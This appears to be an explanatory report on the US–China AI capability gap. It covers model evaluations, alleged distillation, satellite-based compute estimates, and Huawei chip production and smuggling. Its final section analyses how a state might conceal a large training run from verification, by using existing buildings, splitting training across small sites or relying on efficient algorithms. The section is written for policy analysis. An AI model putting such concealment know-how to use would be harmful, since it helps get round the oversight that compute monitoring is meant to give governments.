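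Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two newer Anthropic models. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested only its hacking skills, and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They told it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders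 and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would do against a well-defended company.

The newest Chinese model on NIST's list is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During such a delay, outsiders can test the model only through the developer's own service.

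### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates published in 2026 run from two months to a year.

| Date | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro | about 2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, on V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, open-weight models only | 4 months |
| 2026 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 3–12 months |
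| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | may reach 9 months |

Tom's Hardware reported the Mozilla figure in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The CNAS range appears in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of the Washington think tank's report.

The choice of benchmarks matters most. DeepSeek and CAISI assessed the same model within weeks of each other, and their estimates differed by six months. Random error cannot explain that difference, because CAISI's stated margin of error is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress if American models gained 460 points in eight months.

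Developers have reasons to do well on public tests in particular. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, scores on well-known rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price, and many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. American laboratories do this too, so public tests can overstate the abilities of both Chinese and American models.

CAISI's own figures also depend on the tests chosen. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reports for both, yet CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. One likely reason is that CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 leave out the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had trailed by 33 points. The lower estimate therefore does not show that Chinese models closed the gap by two months.

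Some analysts measure the gap in per cent instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 in May and an average of 10 to 15 over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Percentage gaps tend to shrink as tests become too easy. V4 Pro was at most three points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contests, because neither model had much room left to improve, but 39 points behind on the hacking challenges. A gap of 3 per cent could therefore mean a lag of one month or ten.

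The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows each time an American company releases something better. Nearly all these figures compare released models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which at first went only to selected organisations, scored 57 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, and outsiders have almost no way to learn about them.

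### Distillation

Some of the ability the tests measure may have come from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The companies allegedly drew billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxy services to get around the American companies' restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

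The alleged billions of tokens would be enough to matter in teaching a model to reason, which developers do in a later stage that needs far less data than initial training. DeepSeek says it first trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At one of the later stages of R1's training, it described using about 800,000 examples, which would total a few billion tokens if each ran to several thousand. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that text written by other AI systems could have entered its training data through web pages.

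The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report that November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the officials who expected imitation in 2024 were partly correct, but wrong to think it would be slow.

A model that learned hacking skills from Claude still has those skills, so distillation does not make its test scores false, but it matters more for forecasts. A company that relies on copying will find it hard to overtake the models it copies, and it may fall back if it loses access to them. The nine-month figure comes from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which cites a crackdown on distillation alongside export controls and China's still-maturing chips. If the American companies manage to block distillation and the gap stays the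 same, analysts will know that Chinese laboratories were depending on it less than the agencies believe.

### Does the best model matter most?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this attention to the best model is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through the economy than by inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many more ordinary engineers to use new machinery. Ding's earlier work found China much weaker at adopting technology widely than at producing innovations. On this view, analysts should count trained engineers and the firms that use AI, and worry less about a gap of a few months between laboratories.

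Low prices and open weights could help China here. The CNAS report found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than American equivalents on one platform, and the House committee found them already in wide use across the American economy. But downloads abroad show little about whether Chinese factories and hospitals use AI well, which Ding's argument depends on. His argument also concerns economic power over decades, while a government worried about cyberattacks has to care about the best model now, because a single team could use it without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

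### Proposals for reform

Reformers disagree about what went wrong, so they propose different remedies. Before DeepSeek existed, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, thought the government was neglecting open sources. Its *Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* (Chhabra and colleagues, 2020) proposed a national centre to collect and analyse foreign papers, patents and other public material. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas and colleagues, 2022) then identified 30 Chinese institutions working towards general AI and outlined a "watchboard" to track their progress and issue alerts. A fixed list from 2022 would have missed DeepSeek, founded a year later, so a watchboard would need a way to spot newcomers, such as monitoring large chip purchases.

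The Cipher Brief's 2025 plan would turn a small ODNI office for economic security and emerging technology into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, with power to analyse secret and open material together, plan collection and deal with companies. The National Intelligence Council would also produce regular net assessments of important technologies and brief Congress and the public on them every year. Agencies would use the assessments to decide what to collect.

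Neither plan would do much about a false assumption that everyone involved shares. Riekhof and Lin want scientists and engineers to see what they can build under a rival's constraints. An American team limited to about 2,000 of the weakened chips Nvidia then sold to China, roughly what DeepSeek said it used for V3, could have tested whether export controls ruled out a strong model. They also want an official devil's advocate among policymakers, and reviews of why leaders ignored warnings as well as why analysts failed to give them. Their definition of a strategic surprise is less useful for judging results because it requires a major response, so whether an event counts depends partly on how politicians react.

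Legal and institutional barriers make it hard for intelligence agencies to talk to industry. Executive Order 12333, in force since 1981, limits how they collect information about Americans, including American companies. The Cipher Brief complains that analysts need burdensome bureaucratic clearance before approaching an American company, because the agencies treat the conversation as intelligence collection, and it wants these rules loosened. Some caution is justified because American AI companies, which know more than anyone about their Chinese competitors, also stand to gain when Washington fears those competitors.

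The government has adopted parts of these ideas. The AI Action Plan called for more collection on foreign AI, and the technology section in ODNI's 2026 threat assessment is a small step towards a public net assessment. But in August 2025 ODNI announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40 per cent and close the Strategic Futures Group, a long-range forecasting unit that Langan Riekhof once directed. Outside the government, CSET has built public tools for tracking Chinese research.

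Testing has moved fastest, but CNAS wants an official risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. It and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 in seven days, but only by testing nothing except hacking and basing the overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, objected that CAISI no longer publishes its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026).

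## Counting a rival's chips and data centres

Tests of a published model show what its developer could do a few months ago. To judge what a rival could train next, analysts estimate how much compute it has. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the compute used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

Compute is also easier to observe than talent or ideas. AI chips come from a few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and give off heat that must be removed. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and public records. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of a data centre whose computers draw a gigawatt at about $38 billion.

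### From a roof to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or a building permit, then search satellite images of the area. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units on or around it, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

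Next they measure the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power the computers can draw. The researchers count the cooling units, count and measure the fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then:

power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

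The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

For many servers this second overhead is a factor of about 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts uses about 1,740 watts of the site's supply. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so the researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then convert the total to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

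Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The group's model once produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Satellite images are better evidence of construction progress than of capacity. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion that August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

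### A worked example: Google in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three working buildings in Nebraska, with 237 megawatts for computers and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform:

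199,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six per active parameter per token. The Omaha site could perform that many in half a day.

The amount of computation a building can do depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI assigns each building 79 megawatts. But it credits the first, which opened in April 2024, with 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened around June 2026, with 111,000, because Google's newer chips perform more operations per watt. The table gives the 90-day total, in units of 10^26 operations, for different chips and utilisation rates.

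| Chips in all three buildings | 20% utilisation | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the first building (120,000 H100-equivalents) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| The estimated mix (199,000) | 3.1 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Like the third building (333,000) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

The largest figure is about seven times the smallest. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now do, would roughly double all the figures.

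Estimating power also takes judgement. The group's model gave the seven cooling towers at one Omaha building a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. But an analyst who put that number straight into the formula would get more than twice the 79 megawatts listed for the building, so even an accurate cooling figure is not enough to determine how much power the computers use.

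### The same method in China

Analysts can check pictures of American data centres against permits. For Chinese sites they have fewer permits and company disclosures, so they have to infer more. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest campuses, in Inner Mongolia. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and estimated 286 megawatts for four finished buildings in the other two zones.

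In satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicated which buildings were running. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade shows up in several places. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then counts only about 76 per cent of the capacity, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. That leaves 170 megawatts for the three buildings, or an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

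The Horinger figure assumes that Huawei filled the racks with its own Ascend chips. If the racks held Nvidia B200s instead, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the roof would look the same. Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips, but the assumption would be much weaker for another Chinese company.

No image shows who uses the chips or what they use them for. Companies often keep their rental contracts secret. Even for the Omaha site, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use as speculative.

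### China's total stock

Adding up known data centres would miss much of a country's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the figure at 15 per cent in November 2025. Analysts therefore count chips by how a country obtained them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

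| How China obtained the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Legal chip imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Rented compute is the largest item and the least certain. Chinese companies use data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere, and none of the four main American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. Whether to include rented compute depends on the purpose of the estimate, because Chinese laboratories can train models on it today, but Washington could try to cut off their access in a crisis.

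ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work, and again got about 2.8 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the second author admitted to more guesswork than the first.

### Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI now estimates that the figure was 800,000. In December 2025 McGuire preferred an estimate of 400,000 and used 800,000 only as a deliberately high assumption.

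By then the White House was loosening export controls. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China partly because of estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025), whose chairman asked to see the evidence. The high estimate in December suited this policy, just as the low one in June had suited an official defending the controls. Both may have been honest mistakes, but the missile gap is a good reason to check who gains from an estimate.

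SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) got 2025 about right and then expected output to collapse.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 |
| White House officials, December 2025 | – | "a few million" (910C only) |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
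| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The last row is also an estimate, though its 2026 figure matches what The Wall Street Journal reported about Huawei's plans. If it is roughly right, McGuire's range for 2026 was correct, SemiAnalysis's estimate was too low by a factor of five, and the White House's was far too high, since Epoch AI expects only about 430,000 of the 2026 chips to be 910Cs.

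SemiAnalysis had good reasons for its forecast. Huawei had plenty of processors, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made nearly three million for a Huawei shell company, but it was short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and its foreign stockpile was running out. However, Huawei designed a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, to use slower memory that Chinese factories could already make in quantity. Epoch AI expects that chip to account for half of Huawei's 2026 output. Analysts were right that memory was the main constraint but underestimated how far Huawei could work around it, as observers had underestimated DeepSeek.

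Forecasts of Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's were more accurate than forecasts of its chip numbers. McGuire predicted that Huawei would produce under 3 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, or about 4 per cent in the high case. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. The gap between the two companies is so wide that even a large error in counting Huawei's Ascend chips barely changes it.

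H200 exports have been harder to predict. McGuire modelled three million going to China in 2026. At a hearing in July, officials confirmed for the first time that shipments had begun, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. In August, TrendForce still called successful shipments highly uncertain in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). It expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026, which would leave little room for imports on the scale McGuire modelled.

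### Smuggled chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, perhaps low thousands, of controlled AI chips into China that year, and warned of larger operations later. The warning proved correct: CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

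The CNAS researchers modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that buy in bulk as fronts. They gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of plausible values, then had a computer draw from those ranges many times and record the totals. They also found 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

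Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Half of its method starts from the sellers in China, as CNAS did. The other half starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The researchers thought investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. They based this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because they had no closer comparison.

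Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. With so few large cases, a single discovery can change the estimate. When American prosecutors revealed the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Could a state hide a large AI project?

A government might want to train a dangerous model in secret or break a future agreement limiting training. How much it would have to hide depends on which chips it uses and how long it trains the model. The table shows how much power its computers would need to perform 6 × 10^26 operations, the total from the Omaha example, at the same 40 per cent utilisation.

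| Chip | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 420 MW | about 100 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | about 170 MW | about 40 MW |

A new 420-megawatt campus would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies can also use national technical means that researchers cannot buy, including sharper cameras and heat sensors.

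The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centres when analysts don't already know where to look. Smaller data centres can also sit inside existing buildings. Missile sites stood out in the pictures of 1961, but a secret training run inside one of China's many legitimate data centres would not change how the building looks from outside.

Electricity records could expose an unexplained load, but a 420-megawatt project would use less than 0.05 per cent of China's average consumption, and an aluminium smelter can use as much. Financial records might also help, since the project would cost about $16 billion. But a state can pay from a secret budget, and American investigators cannot order Chinese banks to hand over their records.

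Customs and company records work better outside China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites when it checked. The difference gives investigators a lead, though it does not prove that 50,000 processors went to China. Few investigators are available to follow such leads. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the department's export enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas.

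Sceptics of satellite imagery would track chips instead. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number or type of chips in a data centre, a view that the Federation of American Scientists considers too conservative. Since a few companies make nearly all advanced processors and memory, inspectors could in principle record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. CNAS wants exporters to notify the Commerce Department when a controlled chip leaves the country or changes owner, and chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Officials would then know if 50,000 chips went missing, even before anyone found the data centre housing them.

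Chip tracking depends on controlling the factories, and TSMC's sales to Huawei's shell company show that even a manufacturer outside China can fail to identify its real customer. Tracking would not cover chips already smuggled into China. Beijing would also have to agree to any register of Huawei's Ascend chips, which now make up much of the country's supply.

Distributed training weakens satellite searches more than it weakens chip tracking. A developer could split a training run among five 20-megawatt sites, each too small to attract attention. The sites would have to exchange data constantly, which slows training and requires fast connections. But Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Splitting the run does not reduce the number of chips, so a complete chip register would still show the total.

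Better algorithms weaken both methods by reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. The chips DeepSeek reported using for V3 would draw roughly 3 megawatts, too little to stand out from the air or in electricity records. A limit based on the compute that a dangerous model needs today would become too loose as algorithms improved. A secret attempt to overtake the best American models would still need far more chips than V3 did, because American developers can use the same efficient algorithms on hundreds of thousands of chips.
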